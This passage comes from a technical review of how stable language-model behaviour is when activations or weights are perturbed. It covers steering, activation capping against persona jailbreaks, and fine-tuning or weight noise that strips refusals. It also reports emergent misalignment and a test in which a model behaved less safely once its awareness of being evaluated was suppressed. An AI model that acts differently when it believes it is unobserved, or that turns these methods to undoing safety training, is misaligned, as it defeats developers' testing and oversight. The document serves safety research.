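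As in the phishing example, the first token probably determined the rest of the reply. For safety, the important distance is the opposite one, from refusal to compliance. A tester would need to measure it for many harmful requests.

Their evidence that basins affect behaviour comes from steering between languages. They added a vector to activations from English text so that the model would continue in Chinese. With the best fixed steering strength, the most probable next token was not Chinese 8.2% of the time on web text. This fell to 6.6% when they chose the strength for each activation so that the steered activation landed at the lowest point of the next basin. On Wikipedia text, which they used to tune the fixed strength, the improvement was smaller, from 11.2% to 10.6%. The shape of activation space therefore helps predict how far to steer, although the gain over ordinary tuning is modest.

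### A simpler explanation

In a comment on Heimersheim and Mendel's post, another researcher argued that plateaus can be explained without superposition or a theory of error correction. The argument assumes that a model behaves correctly on ordinary text and reads information along particular directions. Small variations in a prompt change the activations slightly but usually leave the right answer unchanged, so a good model must give nearly the same output for these activations. Training does not require this around activations that no text produces. Random perturbations also change the activations little along the directions that the model reads, as with the linear score earlier.

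Heimersheim replied that this explains why a model should be insensitive, but not what mechanism makes it so. When the perturbation entered at the last layer instead of an early one, the difference between the real and random cases disappeared, so the layers in between must produce it.

Both points seem right, and the two explanations are compatible. Training could reward correct behaviour, and thresholds in the feed-forward parts could produce it. Plateaus appear during training, which fits either explanation. The exponent above 2 slightly favours thresholds, because reading along fixed directions and adding up the squared changes would give exactly 2.

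### The margin at the last step

Plateau experiments follow a disturbance through many layers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, look only at the last step, from the final activation h to the next-token probabilities. Their Token Constraint Bound, which they presented at the ICLR conference, estimates how far h can move before the vector of probabilities changes by more than a tolerance ε:

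bound = ε / √( Σ p(i)² ‖w(i) − μ‖² ).

Here p(i) is the probability of token i, w(i) is the vector whose dot product with h gives that token's logit, and μ is the average of these vectors, weighted by probability. The formula treats the probabilities as linear in h, so it holds only for small changes in h.

They describe the bound as the largest disturbance that the model's top prediction can withstand, but it measures something else. Suppose there are only two tokens, one that starts a refusal and one that starts a compliant reply, with vectors at distance 1 from each other. For ε = 0.1, the formula gives:

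| Probability of refusing | Token Constraint Bound | Smallest change in h that reaches a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.79 | 2.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0 |

At an exact tie, the slightest disturbance determines which token ranks first, yet the bound is almost the same as at 0.6. The bound can also be large when no token is clearly favoured, because each token's probability changes little when the probability is spread over many tokens. Across 309 varied prompts for Llama 3.1 8B, the bound correlated at 0.95 with the effective number of candidate tokens. A tester who cares about the top token should also use the gap between logits.

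Liu and colleagues found the bound useful for choosing prompts. Prompts selected for both accuracy and a high bound had a worst-case accuracy of 65% under perturbation, compared with 40% for prompts selected for the probability of the right answer. Average accuracy was almost the same, at 72% and 70%.

They also give an example of a stable mistake. Llama 3.1 8B solved one school mathematics problem with a bound of 8. Adding "7 days" to the question as a clarification made the answer wrong and raised the bound to 47. With a different instruction and no worked examples, the answer was still wrong and the bound was about 49,000.

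### Recovering in the middle of a reply

A model can also recover from a perturbation over many tokens. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain ordinary topics while adding an unrelated feature to their activations at every token. In one case, they asked Llama 3.3 70B to explain how to calculate probability while steering it towards body positions. The model began to write about standing and sitting, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation.

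Llama 3.3 70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of steered replies, and the four smaller models did so in less than 1%. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 replies. The count would miss any recovery that the model did not put into words. Instructing the model to get back on track if it went off-topic raised the rate to 14.8%.

A model can apparently correct an off-topic reply just by reading its own text, so the restarts don't show that it detects the disturbance in its activations. When the researchers gave an unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic reply, it corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, more often than the steered model did. The steered model's behaviour after a restart is harder to explain. Although the steering continued, the model stayed on topic better than when the researchers supplied an on-topic opening of the same length. Setting 26 features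 associated with self-correction to zero lowered the rate of successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%, so these features account for only part of the recovery.

McKenzie and colleagues point out that such resistance could protect a model against an attacker who alters its activations, but could also make it harder for a developer to steer the model towards safer behaviour.

### Keeping a model in its normal persona

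A developer can also try to enforce a stable region while the model runs. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a ghost and a demon. They subtracted the average activation during role-play from the average under the model's default persona, the helpful assistant its developer trained it to be. A model's position along the resulting direction measures how close it is to that persona.

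They then simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed near the assistant end during coding and writing tasks, but drifted away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or were about the nature of AI. The latest user message predicted a model's position well (explaining 53% to 77% of the variance), but was a poor predictor of how far the model had moved since its previous reply. A practical question could bring the model back, so the drift seems to depend more on what the user has just written than on a gradual build-up.

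Distance from the assistant end correlated moderately with harmful replies to a later request, between 0.39 and 0.52. But it is an incomplete measure of safety, because an angel persona and a demon persona were about equally far from the assistant end, and the demon gave more harmful replies.

To limit drift, Lu and colleagues used activation capping. If v is the assistant direction, with length 1, and τ is the lowest permitted position along it, each activation h becomes

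h − v · min( h·v − τ, 0 ).

With τ = 5, capping moves an activation at position 3 up to 5 and leaves one at position 7 unchanged. Lu and colleagues capped activations in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful replies to jailbreaks that assign the model a persona fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four benchmarks of ability. Those jailbreaks had succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, so between a quarter and just over a third would still have worked after capping. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the threshold by comparing many settings on these same measures, which may make the result look slightly better than it is.

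Capping limits activations along only one direction out of thousands. It also changes the system being tested, so a developer who deploys the cap has to repeat any stability tests with it in place.

### What activations say about prompts

Most users can change a model's activations only by writing text. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that, for practically any trained transformer of the usual design, no prompt produces exactly the activations that steering does. Prompts of limited length can produce only finitely many points in a continuous space, and adding a steering vector almost never moves one of these points exactly onto another. Even if someone picks a vector that produces a match at one token, the next token's activation will almost certainly differ. In tests on three models, they found no prompts that reproduced the steered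 activations.

They conclude that successfully steering a model past its refusals is not evidence that a prompt could do the same. The warning is fair, but the theorem covers only exact matches between steered activations and those that prompts produce. If a steered activation and a prompted one lie on the same plateau, the model's output can be nearly identical for both. Whether prompts come close enough to dangerous steered states to have the same effect is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between behaviours.

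Steering can still give reason to suspect that a model would behave less safely in real use than in tests. Mishra and colleagues cite an Anthropic test in which Claude 4.5 gave almost no unsafe responses under standard conditions. Unsafe behaviour increased when Anthropic steered the model to suppress its awareness of being tested, and one steering vector led to misaligned behaviour in 8% of cases. No prompt would produce exactly those activations, but the model might also not suspect a test when it responds to real users.

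Stability in activation space can support a claim about prompts under strict conditions. If no perturbation up to some size, at any combination of token positions, changes the output by more than the tolerance, then neither does switching to another prompt of the same length whose activations lie within that distance. The experiments above do not establish this, because most perturb a single position and sample only a few directions. Changing an early word usually alters the activations at every later position, and inserting a word also shifts the positions of the tokens after it.

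A tester can check part of the connection by recording the activations for a prompt and its paraphrases and measuring the angles between them. If the plateau ends at 40°, it is relevant evidence about paraphrases that lie 10° away in directions the tester has checked, but not about paraphrases that lie 60° away. Comparing the model's replies to the prompt and its paraphrases is a more direct test.

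Steering an open model and rounding the KV cache can both change activations without a special prompt, so a fragile region is a risk under these perturbations even if no text can produce activations in it.

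## Perturbing the weights

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new data, changes its weights and so can affect its reply to any prompt. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested how far the weights of a chat model can move in a random direction before the model stops refusing harmful requests.

### A flat floor and a steep edge

Their procedure has four steps:

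1. Draw a random number from a normal distribution for every weight. Together these numbers form a direction d.
2. In each layer, rescale d to the length of that layer's own weights.
3. Set the weights to θ + αd for values of α from −0.5 to 0.5, about 0.05 apart.
4. At each value, give the model the first 80 AdvBench requests under greedy decoding, and count every reply without a refusal phrase as a successful attack.

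At α = 0.1, each layer's weights move by a tenth of their norm. Without the rescaling, noise that is negligible in a layer with large weights could overwhelm one with small weights.

Peng and colleagues tested chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. In all four, the attack success rate stayed near its original value for small α and then rose almost in a single step. They call the flat part a safety basin. The shape was similar when they used a trained classifier as the scorer and when they used another set of harmful requests. Llama 2 13B had a wider basin than Llama 2 7B.

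With only 80 requests, the success rate along the floor may vary more than it appears to. Even if none of the 80 attacks succeeds, the 95% upper limit on the rate is 3.7%. High success rates are also hard to interpret. Along one direction, Llama 2 at α = −0.25 solved a simple arithmetic problem and gave guidelines for spreading computer viruses. At α = 0.25 it refused the virus request but called the arithmetic problem unclear. At both ends of the range it wrote gibberish, which is useless but counts as a successful attack if it contains no refusal phrase.

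The floor also depends on the requests. Of six published jailbreak prompts aimed at Llama 2, four worked on the unperturbed model, but some slightly perturbed copies resisted them much better. Attackers found these prompts by searching against particular models, so a small change to the weights plausibly stops them from working. Peng and colleagues mention adding noise to the weights before each reply as a simple defence, but note that an attacker could search for prompts that work on several perturbed copies at once.

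### The VISAGE score

To summarise a safety basin in one number, Peng and colleagues define the VISAGE score. If S(α) is the attack success rate in per cent and the maximum is 100, then

VISAGE = average of 100 − S(α) over random α between −0.5 and 0.5, subject to S(α) < 100.

Taken literally, the condition at the end removes every point where all attacks succeed. The score then no longer depends on how wide the basin is, as these invented cases show:

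| Attack success rate | Plain average | Average with the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0% up to α = ±0.3, then 100% | 60 | 100 |
| 0% up to α = ±0.1, then 100% | 20 | 100 |
| 0% up to α = ±0.1, then 79 of 80 requests | 21 | 21 |

A model with a narrow basin can score as well as one with a wide basin. If one more attack succeeds at each point outside the basin, 80 of 80 instead of 79, the score rises from 21 to 100.

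The paper describes VISAGE as an average depth within the basin and leaves width as a separate measure for future work, which fits the literal reading. Llama 2's score of 85 also fits it. Along the direction checked in the paper, the model's text stopped being fluent beyond about α = ±0.4, a region that covers a fifth of the range. If all attacks there count as successful, an average over every point can't exceed 80. This evidence is only suggestive, because the score averages three directions and some garbled replies may contain a refusal phrase. A tester who reuses VISAGE should keep every point in the average and also report the largest α at which the attack success rate stays within the tolerance.

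Peng and colleagues argue that the score predicts how well a model's refusals survive fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama 2, which scored 85, and Vicuna, which scored 73, on harmful examples. After ten examples, the attack success rate on all 520 AdvBench requests was 85% for Llama 2 and 89% for Vicuna. After 100 examples, the rates were 95% and 97%, so both models had lost nearly all their refusals. The model with the higher score did keep more refusals, but with only two models this would happen half the time by chance. Mixing 100 safe examples with the 100 harmful ones preserved the refusals in both models, so the choice of data mattered far more than the difference in score.

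Later results point the other way. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, used the same definition with 100 directions. They fine-tuned two models on 3,000 randomly chosen examples from Dolly, a harmless instruction dataset:

| Model | VISAGE before | Attack success rate before | Attack success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.5 | 2.1% | 12.7% |
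| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.7 | 3.2% | 9.8% |

The model with the higher score ended up less safe, and the same happened with two other selections of examples. Bach and colleagues set the range of α separately for each model, so the two scores may not be comparable. Even so, the evidence that VISAGE can rank models by their risk under fine-tuning is weak.

### Random, worst-case and fine-tuning directions

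Chen and colleagues compared random directions with the ones that fine-tuning takes. They took the difference between the weights before and after fine-tuning, stretched it to the length of the random noise and moved along it in steps. They did the same with directions found by a search for the greatest damage. For Qwen2.5-7B, the results were:

| Direction | Effect of moving along it |
|---|---|
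| Random | Scores stay nearly constant, then collapse |
| Towards the developer's own long-context version | Much like a random direction |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset | Scores fall sooner and more steeply |
| Ten steps of fine-tuning on compliant answers to AdvBench | Refusals disappear quickly, other abilities last |
| Worst direction found by a search | All abilities are lost at the smallest step |

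The stretched directions go far beyond the point where training stopped, so the plots describe the direction more than the fine-tuned model itself.

Chen and colleagues say that adversarial fine-tuning moves the weights in nearly the worst direction. This seems fair for refusals, because the model quickly learns to begin its replies with "Sure, here is". But performance on mathematics, coding and general knowledge held up well along the same direction, so which direction is worst depends on the metric. A test that tracks only general ability would miss the damage to refusals.

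Bach and colleagues' results suggest one reason why even harmless data can be worse than noise. Fine-tuning may move a model partly back towards the base model, the version from before the developer trained it to be a safe assistant. They fine-tuned a Qwen chat model on the examples with the largest gradients, which have the strongest effect on the weights. Its output probabilities ended up closer to the base model's, and further from the original chat model's, than after training on examples with moderate gradients. Its attack success rate was also higher, at 18.4% compared with 5.8%. The large-gradient examples were often tasks with short answers, such as classification, which differ from a chat model's usual long replies. The explanation remains tentative because the gradients pointed only slightly more towards the base model.

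Chen and colleagues also argue that random noise gives an upper bound on the damage from benign fine-tuning, because training that aims to improve a model should hurt it less than noise does. Their own measurements contradict this when both move the weights the same distance. They trained a GPT-2 model with 127 million parameters on web text and then fine-tuned it on other data. According to the units in their table, fine-tuning on code that moved the weights a distance of about 1.1 raised the loss on the original text from 3.05 to 5.04 nats. Random noise that moved the weights 100 times as far raised it only to 3.13. Fine-tuning on another collection of web text did almost as much damage as fine-tuning on code. If the units are right, passing a random-noise test is little evidence that a model will withstand fine-tuning over the same distance.

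### Does yes-or-no scoring create the flat floor?

The two studies disagree about whether abilities other than refusal have basins. Peng and colleagues saw Llama 2's scores on three knowledge tests change gradually and concluded that the basin shape is unique to safety. Chen and colleagues found basins for knowledge and mathematics too. They attribute the disagreement to scoring, because they marked each finished answer right or wrong, whereas Peng and colleagues used likelihoods. When Chen and colleagues scored by likelihood, their curve was also smooth.

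This raises the objection that the floor is a product of the scoring. Take a request like the phishing example, where the first token decides the reply, and suppose that the logit gap shrinks steadily as α grows:

| α | Logit gap | Probability of refusing at temperature 1 | Greedy reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 98% | refusal |
| 0.1 | 3 | 95% | refusal |
| 0.2 | 2 | 88% | refusal |
| 0.3 | 1 | 73% | refusal |
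| 0.5 | −1 | 27% | compliance |

The gap changes at a constant rate with α, but under greedy decoding the output stays the same and then changes suddenly. If all the requests in a test have similar gaps, their outputs change at about the same α, so the average also drops suddenly.

Chen and colleagues reply that the basin is more than a threshold effect. They added noise to the weights of Qwen2.5-7B nine times and each time asked it for help with hacking a government database. All nine replies were refusals, but their wording changed. Because the model used greedy decoding, the change in wording shows that the noise was strong enough to change which tokens ranked first. They take the consistent refusals as evidence of semantic stability, in which the meaning stays the same even when the words change.

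The example does show that the model was not just repeating the same tokens. But it involves only one request, and every reply they print begins with "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with". The words that decided the outcome therefore never changed, as the threshold explanation predicts when refusal starts with a large lead. Chen and colleagues also observe that easier tasks tend to have wider basins, which larger leads on easy questions would explain too.

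The flat floor is real for someone who always uses greedy decoding, because the model keeps refusing. But it doesn't show that the logit gap is shrinking. A tester can record the gap at each step to see the edge approaching.

Even with yes-or-no scoring, not every ability's score stayed level under small amounts of noise. Qwen2.5-7B's coding score fell from 88% without noise to 80% when the noise on each weight had a standard deviation of 0.003, to 45% at 0.005 and to zero at 0.006.

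### What the weight-space guarantee is worth

Chen and colleagues also apply randomised smoothing to the weights instead of the input, which gives a guarantee for every direction, including the worst. The smoothed score is the average score of copies of the model with noise of standard deviation σ on every weight. If it is p before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning moves the weights by a total length L, the same formula as for inputs puts it afterwards at no less than

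Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − L/σ ).

Their example uses σ = 0.003 and p = 0.9 for safety on AdvBench. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, so the bound falls to one half when L reaches 0.003 × 1.28 = 0.0038. The noise itself is far longer. Qwen2.5-7B has about 7.6 billion weights, so the noise has a length of 0.003 × √7,600,000,000, or about 260. (Chen and colleagues give 251, which corresponds to 7 billion weights.)

They also measured how far real training moves the weights:

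| Change to Qwen2.5-7B | Length | Multiple of 0.0038 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on AdvBench | 0.071 | 18 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, low learning rate | 0.25 | 65 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, higher learning rate | 3.14 | 820 |
| Difference from the base model | 26 | 6,800 |
| Difference from the long-context version | 152 | 40,000 |
| Random noise with σ = 0.003 | about 260 | 68,000 |

Even for the AdvBench run, the shortest of these, the guaranteed score is effectively zero. A length of 0.0038 allows every weight to change by only about 0.00000004. That is tens of thousands of times smaller than the change from typical 4-bit rounding, so the guarantee doesn't cover quantisation either.

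The paper gives σ as 0.003 in some places and 0.01 or 0.03 in others. Even with σ = 0.03, the bound would reach one half at a length of 0.038, only about half of the AdvBench distance. Covering the full AdvBench distance with p = 0.9 would require noise of about 0.055 on each weight, roughly nine times the amount that reduced the coding score to zero.

Chen and colleagues call the guarantee loose and say that common fine-tuning falls outside it. They expect the guarantee to improve with scale, because larger models tolerate more noise. Qwen2.5-32B's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7B model's. But covering the AdvBench run would take about four such doublings, and an attacker could respond by training longer. The guarantee also applies only to models that run with noisy weights. The theorem is sound, but for current models it gives developers no useful assurance about any of these changes.

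Chen and colleagues place more emphasis on the observation that common fine-tuning moves the weights by less than the length of the noise, and so stays within the basin. However, the base model is a distance of only 26 from the chat model, about a tenth of the length of the noise, yet it has not had the training that taught the chat model to refuse. A change much shorter than harmless random noise can therefore undo all of that training.

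### Does longer pre-training widen the region?

Pre-training is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Chen and colleagues saw the basin of their small GPT-2 model widen steadily during this stage. They suggest that continuing pre-training after the loss has mostly stopped improving could make a model more robust to later fine-tuning.

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found the opposite, that models became more sensitive to noise in their weights as they were trained for longer. They trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on between 4 and 128 billion tokens, added Gaussian noise to the weights, and measured the rise in perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. For a fixed amount of noise, perplexity rose more with every increase in training. Because the unperturbed model's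 perplexity was also falling, the rise in loss must have grown even faster. The noisy copies got better at first, because the model improved faster than its sensitivity grew, but beyond some point they got worse again. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern.

A similar effect appeared in OLMo-1B, an open model with published checkpoints. After the same instruction training, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse on an instruction-following test than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. OLMo-7B showed no such loss at up to 3 trillion tokens.

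Much of the conflict may come from how long the models trained relative to their size. A common rule of thumb recommends about 20 tokens per parameter. The studies covered very different ranges:

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Effect of longer pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 127 million parameters (Chen) | up to 160 | wider basin |
| 30 million parameters (Springer) | 130 to 4,300 | more sensitive to noise |
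| OLMo-7B (Springer) | up to about 430 | no loss after fine-tuning |
| OLMo-1B (Springer) | about 2,300 to 3,000 | worse after fine-tuning |

Chen and colleagues' run ended at about the point in training where Springer and colleagues' noise experiments began, so a basin could widen early in training and narrow later. However, none of these experiments followed one model through both stages. The learning rate may also matter. Chen and colleagues compared checkpoints from a single run, in which the learning rate probably fell during training. Springer and colleagues trained a separate small model for each token budget and lowered the learning rate to zero each time, which makes their comparison cleaner. A later paper, *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026), examines the learning rate's role.

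On balance, the evidence suggests that heavily trained models become more sensitive to weight changes as pre-training continues. Llama 3 8B, for example, was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, far beyond the range in which Chen and colleagues saw basins widen. But neither study measured how refusals change with longer pre-training, so the effect on safety is unknown.

### Is there a separate safety subspace?

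If only a few directions in weight space controlled safety, developers could test those directions thoroughly and stop fine-tuning from changing the weights along them. Some proposed defences rely on this idea. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models.

They took the difference in weights between a base model and its chat version, and applied singular value decomposition to the difference in each weight matrix. This splits the change into perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much of the change they account for. The top directions formed the first candidate safety subspace. They built a second candidate from models they had trained specifically to give safe answers.

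They then fine-tuned the safe models on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update that lay in the candidate subspace. The subspace contained about the same share of both updates, and no more than a random subspace of the same size would. If it were specific to safety, it should have contained more of the harmful update. But the part it did contain improved mathematics more than an equally large random part of the update, and it also made harmful answers worse. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions strongly influence behaviour in general.

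Removing the candidate directions did not separate harmfulness from mathematical ability either. After models were fine-tuned on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, deleting the part of the update that lay in the subspace reduced both harmfulness and the gain in mathematics. Deleting random directions reduced harmfulness by about as much, with less loss of mathematical ability.

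They also directly compared the main directions of different updates. In the chat models, the directions of harmful fine-tuning overlapped more with those of mathematics training than with those of the original safety training. Harmful fine-tuning and safety training might be expected to use the same directions, because they have opposite effects on refusals.

These results are strong evidence against defences that block the most prominent directions of safety training, but they don't rule out a small set of safety directions. The overlap score runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to every direction it includes. If two sets of 100 directions share 99 and differ completely in the last, the score is 0.99, even if that last direction alone determines whether the model refuses. The same limitation applies to the test on activations, where harmful prompts did not consistently overlap more with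 one another than with mathematics prompts. That finding is compatible with the refusal direction described earlier, which comes from a difference between averages and may account for little of the total variation.

No known small part of weight space can represent the whole in a test, so a safety test has to include the kinds of fine-tuning that people will do in practice.

### When the misaligned state is the stable one

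A harmful model can also be stable. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models to insert security flaws into code without telling the user. The models then gave dangerous and anti-human answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment.

Chen and colleagues moved the weights of Qwen2.5-7B along the gradients from a dataset of insecure code and a matching dataset of secure code. Refusals failed much sooner in the insecure direction, while general knowledge lasted equally well in both. This helps explain how narrow training can damage safety without making a model less capable. The result does not show how stable the model is once it has become misaligned.

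In *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (ICLR; cited in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, 2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared broadly misaligned models with models that behaved badly only on the narrow task. They found that the broad solution was more stable under perturbation. If this holds generally, training on narrow harmful data may tend to produce broad misalignment because that solution is easier to reach and keep.

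In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) offer some indirect support. They varied the learning schedule of one narrow fine-tuning task, hoping to reach a different solution, but found no strong run that fit the training data equally well and was better aligned on other questions.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment is considerably more brittle than earlier work implied. A handful of aligned examples seemed to remove it almost at once, but this was largely an effect of response length in the training data. After the researchers evened out the lengths, further training could still move models back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour.

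These findings concern different perturbations, so they conflict less than they seem to. A misaligned model may stay misaligned under random changes to its weights but still change its behaviour after training on suitable data. Llama 2 showed the same pattern with a safe behaviour, as its refusals survived random noise but mostly disappeared after training on ten harmful examples.

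## What flat minima do and do not show

A minimum of the loss is flat if the loss stays low when the weights move away from it. Researchers have long hoped that models at flat minima would also perform better on new data and that their outputs would change little when the input changes. The evidence for better performance is mixed and depends heavily on how researchers measure flatness and which models they compare. Flatness gives some protection against input changes that stay very close to the inputs used to measure it, but no reliable protection against larger changes.

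### Measuring sharpness

Let L(w) be the average training loss at weights w. For a small change δ in the weights,

L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

Here g is the gradient, and the Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describe how quickly the slopes of the loss change. At a minimum g is zero, so H determines how much the loss rises. The eigenvalues of H are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions.

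| Measure | Definition | Value near a minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue, λmax | curvature in the steepest direction | – |
| Trace, tr(H) | sum of all the eigenvalues | – |
| Worst-case sharpness | largest rise in loss for any δ of length up to ρ | about ½ρ²λmax |
| Average sharpness | mean rise in loss under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on every weight | about ½σ² tr(H) |

Suppose a model has a million weights, and its Hessian has one eigenvalue of 100 and all the others 0.0001. The trace is about 200, so random noise of length ρ raises the loss by only about 0.0001ρ² on average, while the worst change of the same length raises it by 50ρ². A model that is very flat on average can therefore still be very sharp in the worst case.

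The approximations in the table hold only near a minimum. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) points out that, away from a minimum, the slope dominates worst-case sharpness but cancels out of average sharpness.

### The case for flatness

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued that weights in a flat region need fewer bits to describe. If each weight can vary over a range ten times as wide without affecting the loss, each takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, fewer bits. A shorter description leaves less room for memorising individual training examples.

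PAC-Bayes bounds (the letters stand for "probably approximately correct") turn this idea into a guarantee. Let P be Gaussian noise around some weights w₀ chosen before training, and Q the same noise around the trained weights w. In a standard version, with probability at least 1 − γ over the choice of n training examples,

test error of Q ≤ training error of Q + √( (KL(Q‖P) + log(2√n/γ)) / 2n ),

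where KL(Q‖P) = ‖w − w₀‖²/2σ². At a flat minimum, σ can be larger before the noise increases the training error, and a larger σ makes the last term smaller. With 50,000 examples, a distance of 10 between w and w₀, and γ = 1%, the last term is 45 percentage points for σ = 0.05 and 22 for σ = 0.1.

The bound covers noisy copies of the model rather than the model itself. It depends both on flatness and on how far training moved the weights relative to the noise. An upper bound also may not rank models correctly. Andriushchenko and colleagues give the example of the VC dimension, a classical measure of a model's capacity, which appears in similar bounds but typically correlates with performance in the wrong direction.

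Keskar and colleagues (2016) provided early experimental evidence linking sharp minima to worse performance on new data. They varied the batch size, which is the number of examples over which training averages the gradient. Models trained with large batches reached sharper minima and performed worse on new data. In 2020, Jiang and colleagues found a strong correlation between sharpness and test performance across many small image classifiers. Other researchers objected that Jiang's method could hide cases in which a measure fails to predict performance.

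### One function, two sharpnesses

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets*, Dinh and colleagues (2017) objected that one can make a minimum sharper without changing what the model does. Take a model that multiplies its input by w₁ and the result by w₂, and train it to return 1 for an input of 1. The loss is

L = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)².

Every point where w₁w₂ = 1 is a minimum, and at all of them the model returns its input unchanged. The second derivatives there with respect to w₁ and w₂ are w₂² and w₁², so the trace of the Hessian is w₁² + w₂². One eigenvalue is zero because the loss does not change along the curve of equivalent models, so the other equals the trace.

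| | w = (1, 1) | w = (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Output for input x | x | x |
| Trace and largest eigenvalue | 2 | 100.01 |
| Loss after adding 0.1 to w₂ | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Loss after increasing w₂ by 10% | 0.005 | 0.005 |

Both models do equally well on any new data, although one is 50 times as sharp. They differ only by a reparameterisation, a change that alters the weights but not the function. Large networks allow many such changes. In a transformer, for example, one can multiply the matrix that produces attention queries by 10 and divide the matrix that produces keys by 10.

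Sharpness therefore can't by itself make a model do badly on new data. It could still correlate with performance among the networks that training produces, because training does not pick a parameterisation at random. The difference between (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) also matters to a developer who is concerned about perturbed weights. Rounding both weights to the nearest quarter leaves (1, 1) unchanged but turns (10, 0.1) into (10, 0), a model that always returns zero.

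### Measures that ignore scale

One reply to Dinh and colleagues is adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues proposed in 2021. It perturbs each weight in proportion to its size. The trace then becomes the sum of the diagonal entries of H, each multiplied by the square of the corresponding weight. In the example, this sum is 2(w₁w₂)², which equals 2 at both points.

Another is relative flatness, which Petzka and colleagues introduced in *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020). It considers a single layer and scales that layer's curvature by the size of its weights. A simplified version, which is an upper bound on the original, is

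κ = ‖W‖² tr(H),

where W is the layer's weight matrix and H the Hessian for that layer alone. If w₂ is the layer in the example, κ is w₂²w₁² = 1 at both points. A low κ means a flat minimum, so κ is easier to think of as relative sharpness. Petzka and colleagues' theory links a low value to good performance on new data, provided that the training data are representative and that small changes in the layer's input do not change the correct label.

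Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, derived an explicit formula for the last layer of a classifier. If h is the vector of features entering that layer and p(j) the probability of class j, then for one example

κ = ‖W‖² ‖h‖² Σ p(j)(1 − p(j)).

The sum depends only on the model's confidence. With two classes, it is 0.18 when the model gives its answer a 90% probability and 0.02 at 99%, so a more confident model looks flatter whether or not it is right. Adaptive sharpness has a similar weakness, because multiplying a perfectly fitted classifier's final layer by a large number drives both the loss and the sharpness towards zero. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore measured adaptive sharpness both with ordinary logits and with logits rescaled to a standard spread.

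They then tested whether adaptive sharpness predicts error on new data, using a rank correlation that is 1 when sharper models always have higher error. On large models it did not:

- For 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 22% to 37%, the correlation was near zero or negative.
- For 72 versions of CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, sharpness did not identify the best ones on ImageNet. On altered test sets such as sketches, the sharper models consistently did better.
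- For 50 copies of the language model BERT that differed only in their random seeds, the correlation never exceeded 0.04, even on a test where errors ranged from 45% to 95%.

These models had not all fitted their training data closely, so Andriushchenko and colleagues also trained 200 convolutional networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1% training error. Among convolutional networks with the same augmentation settings, flatter ones did better. But across all the convolutional networks, the correlation was either 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether the logits were rescaled. For the transformers, it was as low as −0.68.

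They suggest that sharpness mostly reflects training settings such as the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The two-weight example shows why this is plausible for ordinary sharpness. With learning rate η, a gradient descent step multiplies a small displacement along a direction of curvature λ by 1 − ηλ, so the displacement grows if λ exceeds 2/η. Any rate above 0.02 would push the model away from (10, 0.1), while (1, 1) is stable at rates up to 1. High learning rates therefore favour flat minima. High rates often help when training a network from scratch, but in fine-tuning they can overwrite useful features, which would explain why flatter versions of CLIP did worse on sketches.

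The right measure of sharpness also depends on the data. Andriushchenko and colleagues analysed a linear model in which each coefficient is the product of two weights. With a suitable scaling, average sharpness is proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, while worst-case sharpness depends only on the largest of them. The two measures can therefore rank the same models in opposite orders. For example, coefficients of (3, 0, 0) have lower average sharpness than (1.5, 1.5, 1.5) but higher worst-case sharpness. Low average sharpness is a good sign if only a few inputs matter, and low worst-case sharpness is a good sign if many do.

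### Sharper models that do better

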